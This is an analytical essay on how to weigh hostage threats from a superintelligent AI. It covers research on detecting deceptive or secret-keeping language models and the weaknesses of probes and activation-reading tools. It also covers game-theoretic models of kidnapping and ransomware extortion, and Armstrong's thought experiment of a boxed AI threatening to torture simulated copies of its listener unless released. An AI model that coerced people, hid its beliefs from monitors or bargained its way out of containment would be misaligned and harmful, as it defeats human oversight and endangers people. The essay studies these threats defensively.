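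Training for honesty is the hard part. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the graders make mistakes with a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the graders. Their second theorem shows that training may still produce a simulator if the graders make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. This theorem covers any training method that has no preference among equally capable systems, including every method that depends on behaviour alone. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a simulator, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system. The proof also assumes that the AI and its questioners divide the world into the same variables, which may overestimate the questioners.

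All of this concerns developers who choose how to train their own AI. In a hostage case, the counterparty would be questioning a finished system that it had not trained and that wanted something from it. If the captor had answered truthfully whenever the counterparty could check, that would be little evidence that its other answers were true.

### Reading beliefs from the inside

Looking inside the two reporters may therefore be the only way to tell them apart. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers set the weights using examples they have labelled honest or deceptive.

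Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute (*Did you lie?*, 2026) and found an error in how the code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

They then ran harder tests. When they simply instructed 31 models to lie about trivia, four lie detectors worked fairly well, and worked better on more capable models. They also trained 13 models to hide a belief and checked the models' written reasoning for signs of it. One model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked.

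On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that read activations or word probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50. If the errors fall equally on lies and honest answers, even the best score, 0.65, gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. A fourth detector, an AI that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen cases where that reasoning revealed the lie. They conclude that high-confidence claims about what a model believes are "well out of reach" for current methods. None of their models had been under pressure to defeat the detectors.

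*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) suggests one reason why probes fail. In its experiments, a model holds a secret bit (one or zero) and must tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. As in the vault example, the training cases can be ambiguous. A probe trained only on cases where the model tells the truth can't distinguish "the true answer" from "the answer the task calls for", because in those cases they are the same. It may learn the second and then fail when the model lies to the rival. The average score across four models fell to 0.376, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The truth was still in the activations, since probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases recovered it perfectly in one set of tests.

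This also shows that a cure would require examples of deception in which someone already knows the truth. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for the kind of deception that matters most, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. A model that gives false answers might be doing that, but it might also be playing a role that the prompt suggested or responding automatically to a trigger, much as an opossum plays dead. A detector that works on automatic responses may not work on strategic deception.

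Other researchers have tried to translate activations into ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These models did better than earlier methods that examine a model's internals at uncovering secrets that researchers had trained models to keep. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of models. The first explains an activation in writing without being asked a question, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

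Anthropic used this method on its own Claude models. The explanations suggested that Claude recognized a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of the ordinary conversations it examined. In another experiment, investigators tried to find a hidden motive researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it. Recovering something the model had not disclosed is real progress, but the investigators still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the model was much weaker than the best of 2026. Anthropic also warns that the explanations can be wrong, and that claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text it was reading.

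How wrong the explanations can be depends partly on how training starts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* compares a pair of models whose training started from sensible explanations with a pair that started from deliberately false ones. The second pair reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, accounting for 68% of their variation against 70%, although 99.3% of its statements about the text were implausible. About 92% of the first pair's statements were implausible too. These results come from a small, older model, and Anthropic's version did considerably better, especially on the general theme of a text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while describing it falsely. The results still support that objection, so a good reconstruction,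 like a perfect score in the vault, doesn't rule out a false report.

Examining the captor's internals could help verify a hostage claim if it showed whether the captor believes it holds living prisoners. In all of these experiments, people had the model, could run it as often as they liked, and mostly knew what it was hiding. A government facing a superintelligence would have none of these advantages. The captor would have to hand over its weights voluntarily, and the government would then have to verify that they were really the captor's. Another AI might read the weights more skilfully, but it would need known cases on which to test its readings.

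### Channels the captor did not prepare

Rossel would not have learned much more by looking harder at Theresienstadt, nor would the diamond's owners by buying a sharper camera, because someone else had decided what they would see. An inspection is informative only if it uses a channel that the captor did not prepare. Denton's blinking was one such channel. The predictor's activations may be another, as long as their content comes from predicting the video and not from trying to satisfy whoever reads them.

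The counterparty also needs some reason to believe that the captor hasn't tampered with the channel. Denton's message provided one because it damaged the people who let it out. Another can be the age of a record, as with the paper register that was locked away before the captor could reach it. Human captors also leave channels open by mistake, but a counterparty shouldn't expect a superintelligence to make many such mistakes.

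Ten sources may be little more informative than one, because a captor thorough enough to prepare nine would probably have prepared the tenth. The counterparty would also have to work out which source to believe. Its best clue would be a detail that didn't fit the rest, such as a bruise on the mayor of a town where everyone otherwise seems content.

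## What an unproven hostage is worth: Selten's kidnapping game

Even after questions and inspections, a counterparty may be only 10% confident that the captor holds anyone, yet it must still respond to the demand. How much it should concede depends on how much it would lose if the hostages were real and came to harm, and on how likely the captor is to harm them. *Simple Game Model of Kidnapping*, by the German economist Reinhard Selten (1976), shows how to combine those two quantities when nobody doubts that there is a hostage. The model can then be extended to include doubt about whether the hostage exists.

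### Why a kidnapper gets paid at all

Selten's game has two players, a kidnapper and the hostage's family. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates it step by step. The kidnapper first decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he demands a sum *D*, and the family offers a sum *C* between zero and *D*. He then either releases the hostage in return for *C* or kills the hostage and gets no money. Finally, the police catch him with probability *q*. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its ransom back. If the hostage dies, the family suffers a loss *W*, which Selten expresses in money so that it can be compared with the ransom.

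Game theorists solve such a game backwards from the last move. Once the family has made its offer, the kidnapper gains nothing by killing the hostage. He would lose the ransom, and his punishment if caught would be at least as heavy as if he had released the hostage. A kidnapper who cared only about his own interests would therefore accept any offer, however small, and a family that knew this would offer next to nothing.

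Selten's way out was to let the kidnapper act against his own interests. With probability

*a*(1 − *C*/*D*)

he kills the hostage because the offer is too low. The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, is the chance that he kills if the family offers nothing. The danger shrinks in proportion as the offer grows, and disappears when the family offers everything he asked for. If *a* is 0.5, an offer of half the demand leaves a 25% chance of a killing.

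Now imagine a family that is about to offer almost the whole of *D* and is wondering whether to add the last dollar. On average the dollar costs it only 1 − *q*, because the police may recover the ransom. Adding it lowers the chance of a killing by *a*/*D*. Each killing avoided saves the family *W*, but it also means paying a ransom that the family would otherwise have kept, at an average cost of (1 − *q*)*D*. The last dollar is worth adding if

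(*a*/*D*) × (*W* − (1 − *q*)*D*) ≥ 1 − *q*

Each dollar does a little less good than the one before, so a family that would add the last one will pay in full. Rearranging gives the largest demand that the family meets in full:

*D* = *aW* / ((1 + *a*)(1 − *q*))

This is also the kidnapper's best demand, because if he asks for more, the family offers less. If *W* is 100, *a* is 0.5 and the police have no chance of catching him, he should ask for 33.3. If he asked for 60, the family would offer 20 and the hostage would die one time in three. If he asked for 100 or more, the family would offer nothing.

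So the kidnapper can ask for more when the family has more to lose or when he is more likely to kill. He can also ask for more when the police are better at catching kidnappers, because a family is more willing to pay if it expects to get its money back. Good policing still discourages kidnapping, because a kidnapper who is caught loses the ransom and is punished. Iqbal and colleagues add that the police can avoid driving up ransoms by concentrating on kidnappers who have killed.

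If the kidnapper makes his best demand, the family pays in full and the hostage always survives, but if *a* were zero, the ransom would be zero too. For a superintelligence that nobody can arrest, *q* is zero. Its *a* is harder to estimate. Human kidnappers lose their tempers, but there is no particular reason to expect an AI to do so. It might instead bind itself in advance to carry out the threat. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) discusses such commitments between states, including automatic retaliation systems, and points out that they work only if the opponent can see them and knows they cannot be undone. An opaque captor would have trouble meeting that condition unless it could let the counterparty read its code.

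### Adding doubt about the hostage

Neither Selten nor Iqbal and colleagues consider a kidnapper who has no hostage. The extension below adds this case, which requires only one change to the family's calculation.

Let *p* be the counterparty's credence that the captor really holds a hostage. Assume that *q* is zero and that a bluffer keeps whatever it receives. A hostage then dies only if there is one *and* the captor kills, which has probability *pa*(1 − *C*/*D*). In every other case the counterparty loses *C*, whether it has bought a release or enriched a bluffer. This is Selten's game again with *pa* in place of *a*. The last dollar is worth adding if

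(*pa*/*D*) × (*W* − *D*) ≥ 1

and the largest demand that the counterparty meets in full is

*D* = *paW* / (1 + *pa*)

With *W* at 100 and *a* at 0.5, this gives:

| Credence that a hostage exists | Largest demand met in full | Demand at which the offer falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 33.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moderate doubt lowers the ransom less than one might expect. At even odds, the captor still gets 60% of what a proven hostage would bring, and credence has to fall to 40% before the ransom halves. In this model, an unverifiable threat loses most of its force only when credence is low to begin with.

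The probability that the hostages exist and the probability that the captor would harm them enter the formula only as a product. A captor that certainly has hostages but has a 5% chance of harming them can demand no more than one that has a 10% chance of holding hostages and a 50% chance of harming any it holds. Perfect proof of life is therefore worth very little to a captor that nobody expects to carry out its threat.

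A larger *W* can make up for a smaller *p*. At a credence of 1%, the captor could still demand 33.3 if the loss were 6,700 instead of 100. A captor who threatens astronomical numbers of simulated people is trying to exploit this.

The last column of the table shows that real hostages can die because their captor overestimates how far the other side believes it. A truthful captor might demand 33.3, the price of a proven hostage, from a counterparty that thinks the hostage is as likely to be fake as real. The counterparty's best offer is then nothing, and the hostage dies half the time.

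All of these figures depend on Selten's assumption that a partial payment makes the hostages partly safe. If the captor makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, the calculation is simpler. Let *r* be the chance that the captor harms the hostages after a refusal and *s* the chance that it harms them even after payment. The counterparty should pay up to *p*(*r* − *s*)*W*. At a credence of 10%, with *r* at 0.5 and *s* at zero, this is 5, close to the 4.8 in the table. If the captor would harm the hostages 30% of the time even after payment, the figure drops to 2. If the captor would do the same thing whatever the answer, the counterparty should pay nothing, however many hostages the captor can produce.

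### When anyone can claim to have a hostage

So far we have assumed that *p* is fixed. In practice, a ransom attracts people who have no hostage, as the Guthrie family discovered, and their messages make every other claim less believable.

Suppose it costs 1 to make a convincing false claim. As long as such claims earn more than 1, more bluffers will try, and each newcomer lowers the credence that any given claim deserves. They stop when the ransom has fallen to 1. With the same *W* and *a* as before, that happens when *p* is about 2%, or some 48 false claims for every true one. More generally, if a bluff costs *c*, credence settles at

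*p* = *c* / (*a*(*W* − *c*))

The captor with a real hostage can then collect no more than the bluffers do. It would have got 33.3 if nobody else had written.

A larger loss *W* would not raise the ransom. If *W* rose to 10,000, more bluffers would join until credence fell to about 0.02%, and the ransom would still be 1. A huge threat can make up for weak evidence only if a larger prize does not attract more liars.

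Even an imperfect test would help the truthful captor a great deal. Suppose a captor with a hostage always passes, one bluffer in twenty passes, and the counterparty ignores anyone who fails. A bluffer then collects one time in twenty, so bluffing stops being profitable once the ransom falls to 20. The table gives a ransom of 20 when the counterparty is 50% confident in a claim that has passed. The truthful captor's income rises from 1 to 20. A kidnapper with a live captive therefore has his own reasons to cooperate with proof of life, and his cooperation may well keep the captive alive.

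### A single captor

If a superintelligence has defeated its rivals and is the only party that could hold hostages, false claims from forty-nine other callers won't lower the counterparty's credence to 2%. Credence then depends on how likely the counterparty thought it was, before hearing the claim, that the superintelligence held hostages, and on how often a superintelligence without hostages would claim to have some.

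If a government starts with 20% credence that the captor has hostages, a hostage claim is worth 9.1 to the captor. Bluffing subtracts 1 from that, so a captor without hostages will always bluff. The claim therefore leaves the government's credence at 20%, and the captor can still demand 9.1.

With a single captor, the government's credence that the hostages exist can't be lower than 2% after a claim. If the government had started at 1%, a captor that always bluffed would gain only 0.5 from each bluff and lose 1 by making it. A captor without hostages would do better to bluff about half the time, which would make the claim just informative enough to raise the government's credence to 2%. These figures assume that the captor knows how sceptical the government is, as a superintelligence probably would.

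But a captor also chooses whether to take hostages. If the counterparty can't tell a true claim from a false one, and pretending takes less effort than capturing and holding people, the captor has no reason to take real hostages. A counterparty that realizes this should lower its credence that the hostages exist, perhaps nearly to zero, and then bluffing no longer benefits the captor either. On this argument, the lack of a reliable test protects people, and a test that only a real captor could pass would give an AI a reason to take hostages.

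I would not put much weight on this argument, since it fails whenever the captor already has captives. An AI that stored brain scans in case a buyer turned up, as Greenblatt imagines, would have spent most of the resources it needed before it made any threat. The argument also fails if the captor benefits from keeping people in some other way, or if it can't convincingly pretend to hold a person without running that person's emulation.

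### What silence is worth

A counterparty can also learn from what a captor fails to prove. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why, using the example of a seller whose closed boxes each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent, but cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying so. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six. The seller foresees this and discloses the true number.

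*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can hide any of his data but falsify none of it. The buyer does best to be extremely sceptical about whatever is missing, and the salesman then does best to hide nothing that matters. Economists call this unravelling, because the sellers with the best goods speak up first, which makes silence look worse and pushes the next best to speak.

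If a captor could easily prove its claims, the counterparty should believe only what it proves. If it says it holds ten thousand people but proves six hundred, the counterparty should assume it holds only six hundred, and if it proves none, that it holds none. Grossman's result covers only facts that an outsider can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond, and not a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. It therefore fits a count of living bodies better than a claim that a simulated person is suffering.

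People don't always reason this way. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told unless they got repeated feedback. A government facing its first hostage claim from a superintelligence would have had no such feedback.

### When the captor may have nothing to show

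Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about information that would move their share price. One answer is that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that. Investors then can't treat silence as an admission, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), later models also conclude that unravelling fails when the sender cannot prove a lack of evidence.

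In Grossman's apple example, suppose half the sellers cannot prove what is in their boxes, and every number of apples from zero to 100 is equally likely. By the formula for Dye's model in Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sellers who can prove their number do so only if they have more than about 41 apples. The buyer would then expect a silent seller's box to hold about 41 apples, instead of none. Even if only one seller in ten lacked proof, the buyer would still expect about 24.

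Families of kidnapping victims face the same problem. In the earlier example, a caller's silence lowered the family's credence from 50% to about 17%. In the extended version of Selten's game, that drop reduces the largest demand the family meets in full from 20 to 7.7. A bluffer that says nothing further can still collect 7.7 because some real kidnappers also stay silent.

The counterparty can't assume that a superintelligence of unknown abilities could prove a true claim, because great ability also makes forgery easier. The more a captor can forge, the fewer things the counterparty can accept as proof. If the counterparty would accept nothing, a truthful captor has no proof to offer, so a captor's silence is no evidence about whether its claim is true.

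A counterparty should therefore list the tests that would convince it, then ask whether a truthful captor could pass them. A captor with thousands of living prisoners could easily hand over one whose name the government had picked from its old register, so a refusal would count against its claim. A captor with emulations might have no equivalent test it could pass, so its failure to provide proof is weaker evidence of a bluff, which gives a bluffer a reason to claim emulations.

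Disclosure can also expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country whose army is strong but has a weak point in one of two places. The country could avoid a war by letting the other side's inspectors see its strength, but they would also see where to attack. It therefore keeps them out, and war follows. A captor whose proof would reveal where it keeps its hostages is in much the same position.

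Selten's game suggests how much such a captor would risk to prove its claim. If the counterparty starts at even odds and draws no conclusion from silence, a truthful captor gets 20 by staying silent and 33.3 by proving its claim, so it will stay silent if proof costs more than 13.3. At a starting credence of 10%, proof would gain it 28.6. The more sceptical the counterparty, the more a truthful captor would give up to convince it, and the more suspicious its silence becomes. At even odds, if proof costs between 13.3 and 33.3, either reading of silence can sustain itself. If the counterparty treats silence as a confession, truthful captors will prove their claims and only liars will stay silent. If it draws no conclusion from silence, truthful captors will stay silent too, so silence won't distinguish them from liars.

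### Hurting some hostages to make a point

A captor that can't prove its intentions with words may try to prove them by starting to carry out its threat. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) describes Jigsaw, a program that locked a victim's files and demanded a ransom of $20 to $150. It permanently erased some files every hour and deleted the rest after 72 hours. Victims could tell the threat was real because they could watch their files disappear.

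Jigsaw's victims knew that their files had existed and could see that they were gone. A counterparty that has never seen the hostages can't check whether they exist or have been harmed. If the captor sends a video of a captive being hurt, it may have invented both the captive and the injury, since a captor that can fake a captive can fake an injury with almost no extra effort.

Hurting hostages can raise *a*, the captor's apparent willingness to harm, but it doesn't raise *p*, the counterparty's credence that the hostages exist, unless the counterparty can confirm the harm independently. At a credence of 10%, raising *a* from 0.5 to nearly 1 would raise the largest demand met in full from 4.8 to about 9.1. Convincing proof that the hostages existed would raise that demand from 4.8 to 33.3 with *a* still at 0.5. Hurting hostages also leaves the captor with less to threaten, since the counterparty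 won't pay to prevent an injury that has already happened.

Carrying out part of a threat can hurt a truthful captor more than a bluffer. Slantchev observes that the maker of a threat loses something only if the threat fails, which is why a bare threat is so easy to make. Carrying out part of it is meant to make the captor lose something in advance. But a captor that kills a real prisoner has one fewer, while a bluffer that fakes the killing loses nothing. If the two videos look alike, the truthful captor has lost a prisoner to send the same message. With emulations, neither loses much, because a captor can restore a damaged one from a copy.

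Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes adversaries who know the other side is interpreting their actions and act accordingly. A captor that hurts one hostage on camera has chosen the hostage, the injury and the moment for their effect. *Factors of extortion scenarios* recommends that a rational party respond only to the strength of such signals, because a threatener wants to look committed whatever it intends. The essay also notes that carrying out part of a threat is no use when the threat concerns the distant future. For example, an AI that threatens to punish people after a takeover can't begin that punishment now.

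Forgery is not a concern if the captor hurts people whom the counterparty can observe directly, such as the inhabitants of a city that still has working telephones and hospitals. Their deaths would be good evidence that the captor is willing to kill. They would not show whether it holds anyone in secret, but a captor able to kill people in the city would have little need for secret hostages, since it could threaten the remaining inhabitants.

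## Extortion over stolen data

Criminals who break into company networks often make two threats at once, only one of which the victim can check. The ransoms they collect are about the closest thing there is to market data on how much victims will pay over a threat they can't verify.

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can open them without a key, which the attackers sell. The victim can check this threat by trying to open the files, and can test the key after paying. In November 2019 a gang called Maze also threatened to publish files it had copied. Other gangs adopted this practice, known as double extortion, and some now steal data without encrypting it.

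Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may see no sign of the theft. Its logs might record the transfer, but attackers delete logs, and some companies set up their monitoring badly. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) studied 452 attacks that victims had reported to the Dutch police or to a company that helps victims respond to attacks. In about half of the cases, the researchers couldn't tell even with hindsight whether the attackers had taken any data.

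### What a sample shows

Attackers often support a claim of theft with a few of the files or with a file tree, which lists the folders and file names on a network. An intruder can make such a list without copying any files. A genuine payroll file proves that the attackers have that file, but it doesn't show how much else they copied, because an attacker who copied only ten files could present the same ten as one who copied ten million.

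The victim would learn more by choosing the files itself. If it has its own index, it could name 20 files at random and demand copies, much as a government could draw names from an old population register. It would first have to lock the attackers out of its network, because otherwise they could fetch whatever it asked for.

Attackers can also lose a ransom by providing evidence of theft. In four of the six negotiations that Meurs and colleagues describe, the ransom note claimed theft without evidence and the victim wasn't convinced, although two of the four paid anyway to get their files back. In the other two, the attackers sent a list of files. One victim had backups but paid because the attackers had customer data. The other saw nothing important on the list and refused to pay, and the attackers published its data.

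No data from the four victims who doubted the theft claims appeared on a leak site, which suggests that the attackers were bluffing. This is weak evidence, since two of the victims had paid and some gangs publish only the data of large organizations. The full dataset does include attackers who claimed a theft that the researchers believe never happened, and others who stole data without mentioning it.

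### Why attackers claim theft either way

Meurs and colleagues also built a game-theoretic model of these claims. The attackers know whether they copied any data, while the victim knows only the probability *α* that they did. The attackers set a ransom and decide whether to send evidence of theft, which costs more if they have to fake it. The victim then pays or refuses.

If it refuses, it loses *V*, the cost of recovering without the key, and also *T*, the damage to its reputation, if the attackers have its data. If it pays, it loses the ransom and *L*, the legal and other costs of paying criminals. The most it will pay is therefore

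- *V* + *T* − *L* if it is sure that the attackers have its data
- *V* − *L* if it is sure that they don't
- *V* + *αT* − *L* if it can't tell.

For a typical attack, the researchers set *α* at 0.6, *T* and *L* at 10 and *V* at 20, in arbitrary units. An attacker with no data can then collect 16 instead of 10 by pretending to have some, and an attacker who has the data collects 16 instead of the 20 it could get with proof.

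The game has five stable outcomes, including some in which only attackers with data send evidence and some in which nobody does. The researchers think the most likely outcome in practice is that all attackers claim theft, whether or not it happened, because evidence costs little to produce. With the numbers above, this outcome is stable as long as faking the evidence costs less than 6. Evidence would reliably separate thieves from bluffers only if it cost a bluffer more than 10 and a thief less than 10.

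Making evidence harder to fake can help the attackers. In another of their examples, raising the cost of a fake from 2.5 to 7.5 increases the attackers' average profit from 3.95 to 4.95. Attackers who stole nothing stop wasting money on fakes, and those who did steal data can charge the full price because victims believe them.

In the Dutch data, attackers earned more when they had stolen data. Among cases where the researchers were fairly confident whether a theft had occurred, 37.5% of victims paid after a theft and 28.9% paid without one. The average demand after negotiation was about €1.77 million with theft and €135,000 without, though attackers who stole data may also have picked richer victims. *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2023) cites a follow-up on 429 attacks, which found that theft had no significant effect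 on how often victims paid, but that those who did pay paid 5.5 times as much when attackers had taken data.

Their own paper adds a second kind of ignorance, which is that attackers often don't know how much the stolen files are worth to the victim. If they ask for too much, victims whose files matter little refuse, and if they ask for too little, victims with sensitive files pay less than they would have been willing to. In the paper's three examples, this lowers the attackers' expected profit by up to 18 to 23%. The paper advises victims to keep the value of their data secret, which would be harder against a superintelligence that could predict its counterparty well.

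Both models assume that payment keeps the data from leaking. For a victim who is sure the data was stolen, this is the most doubtful part of the deal.

### Proving that no copy remains

In one of the six negotiations, the attackers offered to supply a "wiping log" after payment. Such a log is a text file, and an attacker who had kept the data could write an identical one. A video of the deletion would show only that one copy had been deleted. To prove that no copy remained, the attackers would have to open every drive that they or their associates had ever used and then prove that there were no others, which nobody can do for an ordinary digital file. Even attackers who deleted all their own copies could not vouch for partners who had access to the data.

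In February 2024, police from several countries raided LockBit, then a leading ransomware gang, and found data that the gang had promised to delete after victims paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) notes that many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong commercial reason to keep its word. Kidnappers can build a reputation for releasing hostages because everyone can see whether a hostage comes home. LockBit's victims could see only that their data had not leaked so far, which would have been true whether or not the gang had deleted it.

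A gang can also break its promise through carelessness. In June 2026 a new group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market-intelligence company. Klue told its customers that Icarus had said it was taking steps to delete the data, reportedly after a ransom payment. Someone then seems to have hacked Icarus. Another group posted data that appeared to come from Klue's customers and threatened to "leak everything" unless those customers paid. Coveware says this group had the victims' names and samples of the data, but that does not prove it had everything.

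In October 2026 an unidentified person published the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, a Russia-based gang that steals data from American law firms. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret.

Insurers have done much to make kidnapping predictable, but they haven't done the same for extortion over stolen data. *Insurance as Crime Governance* reports on a workshop of 25 specialists in the two crimes. Anja Shortland co-wrote the paper for RUSI, a British security think tank. It found that cyber insurers had not identified tactics for reducing ransoms, especially for stolen data. The participants agreed that kidnap negotiators' methods could not serve as a blueprint.

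### Who still pays

In the third quarter of 2025, 23% of victims paid, as did 19% of those who had suffered only data theft, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) gives the latest exact rates, which were record lows of 19% and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware says that both rates rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026 but stayed close to those lows.

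All these figures come from cases handled by Coveware, an incident-response firm owned by Veeam, which sells backup software. Both companies benefit if businesses conclude that they should prepare for attacks instead of paying, and Veeam acknowledges that the cases are not a representative sample. Other firms' figures also show that most victims refuse to pay, though the percentages differ. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the share of clients who paid at GuidePoint, another response firm, fell in a year from half (of 18 clients) to just under 21% (of 29). Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, quotes an estimate of about 28% for 2025 from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments.

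The 19% includes victims who suffered only theft, so the rate among the other victims must have been higher. If theft-only cases made up half of the total, it was 23%. On that assumption, victims of theft alone, who couldn't verify the threat, gave in about two-thirds as often as victims of other attacks, which usually included a threat they could verify. The difference would probably be larger if unverifiable threats were nearly worthless.

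It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from doubt. Paying rarely frees a company from its legal duty to report a breach, so the company suffers much of the embarrassment anyway. Leaks may also do less harm than victims fear, since a study of ransomware victims republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that customers and the public can be more forgiving than some victims believe. In the model by Meurs and colleagues, a victim with no encrypted files has a *V* of zero. If *T* and *L* are both 10, that victim should pay nothing even if the attackers prove the theft and keep their promise.

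Better backups help explain why fewer victims pay for decryption keys, but not why fewer pay over theft alone, since a backup doesn't stop a leak. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the gang Cl0p's first mass data-theft campaign, which exploited file-transfer software made by Accellion. Victims at the time had little confidence that they could work out what the attackers had taken, yet they paid more often than victims do now, so doubt about a theft doesn't always weaken the threat. Many probably assumed the worst, and Coveware adds that many organizations saw payment as a practical way to make the problem go away.

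The law firms are the best evidence that victims may pay a lot of money for a promise nobody can verify. One firm had no doubt about the theft, because it knew that an intruder had entered its New York office and copied files to a flash drive. Martin (2026) reports in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* that the firm's executives had authorized a payment of $1 million. They wanted proof that the Silent Ransom Group would destroy every copy, and cited LockBit as their reason for asking. The gang claims roughly $200 million in settlements in its own records. Nobody has verified that total, but Chainalysis linked payment addresses in the leak to known extortions by the gang. Coveware says large payments to the gang pushed up the average payment it recorded for the second quarter, which rose 176% to $1.88 million.

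These firms had more to lose from a leak than most companies, and making one even slightly less likely could be worth millions to them. The extended version of Selten's game would predict this.

Coveware expects that some gangs may return to threats that victims can see, because payments for stolen data have become less common and less predictable.

### When the stolen file is a person

An emulated captive is stored as a file, so it can be copied just as stolen data can. A captor that promised to delete its emulated captives could wipe one set of copies in front of inspectors and keep another, so its deletion log would be no better evidence than a ransomware gang's. Releasing a living prisoner is more like handing over a decryption key, because the other party receives something it can examine.

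An emulation does not suffer while it is only stored. Hurting it requires running it, which uses chips and electricity for as long as the suffering lasts, whereas publishing a stolen file takes moments. An inspector who could account for all the computing in a facility might therefore rule out suffering there without finding every copy of the emulation.

In other ways the counterparty is worse off than a company whose data is stolen. A company that pays may later find its files online, and other victims can learn from its experience. An emulation could suffer on a machine no outsider sees, so neither the counterparty nor the captor's next target would learn that payment had failed to prevent the harm. Copying could also do more harm, because every running copy of an emulation might be another victim, whereas further copies of an already public file do little extra damage.

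Storing the captives would take almost no resources, as was true of LockBit's stolen data. Secretly hurting them after payment would use computing power and win no further concessions. Unless it had some other reason to hurt them, a captor would do better to store them and make another demand later. Suppose the counterparty would pay 100 for the captives' permanent safety, but expects a 90% chance of another demand after each payment. If it plans to pay every time, it should expect to make ten payments and should pay no more than 10 each time.

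## The boxed AI that claims to be torturing copies of its listener

A captor that keeps people as files could also make a file of the person it is negotiating with. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, based a thought experiment on this possibility. An AI runs on an isolated computer, or "box", and can talk to one listener, who can either release it or reset it.

The AI says that if the listener refuses to release it, it will create several million conscious copies of the listener and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that each copy will start in the situation the listener was in five minutes ago, relive everything that has happened since, and face the same choice, and that it will torture only the copies that refuse. It then asks how certain the listener is of being outside the box.

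The opening threat is an ordinary hostage claim, which works only if the listener believes the copies will exist and cares about them. The closing question works even on selfish listeners, because they might be one of the copies.

The threat also seems to work without proof, because the AI only needs the listener to accept that it may be able to make copies. The counterparties in earlier cases knew that they were free and wondered about the captives. Armstrong's listener can't use a challenge question to find out whether they are the original, because a copy would have the same memories, and looking around doesn't help because a copy would see the same room. Such observations are equally likely for the original and a copy, so their likelihood ratio is 1.

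How worried the listener should be depends on how likely the AI is to be running copies and, if it is, how likely the listener is to be one of them. Philosophers had already argued about the second question.

### Dr. Evil's duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which Dr. Evil knows never lies, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message, and the Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

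The general principle is that if several people in the same world have indistinguishable experiences, and you know you are one of them, you should give equal credence to being each. Elga supports it with a story about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Suppose Al trusts his memories enough to wake up 90% sure he is the original. The toss doesn't affect whether he is the original, so he gives 9% credence to both "heads, and I am Al" (0.1 × 0.9) and "tails, and I am the duplicate" (0.9 × 0.1). If he then learned that one of those two was true, he would have to consider heads and tails equally likely.

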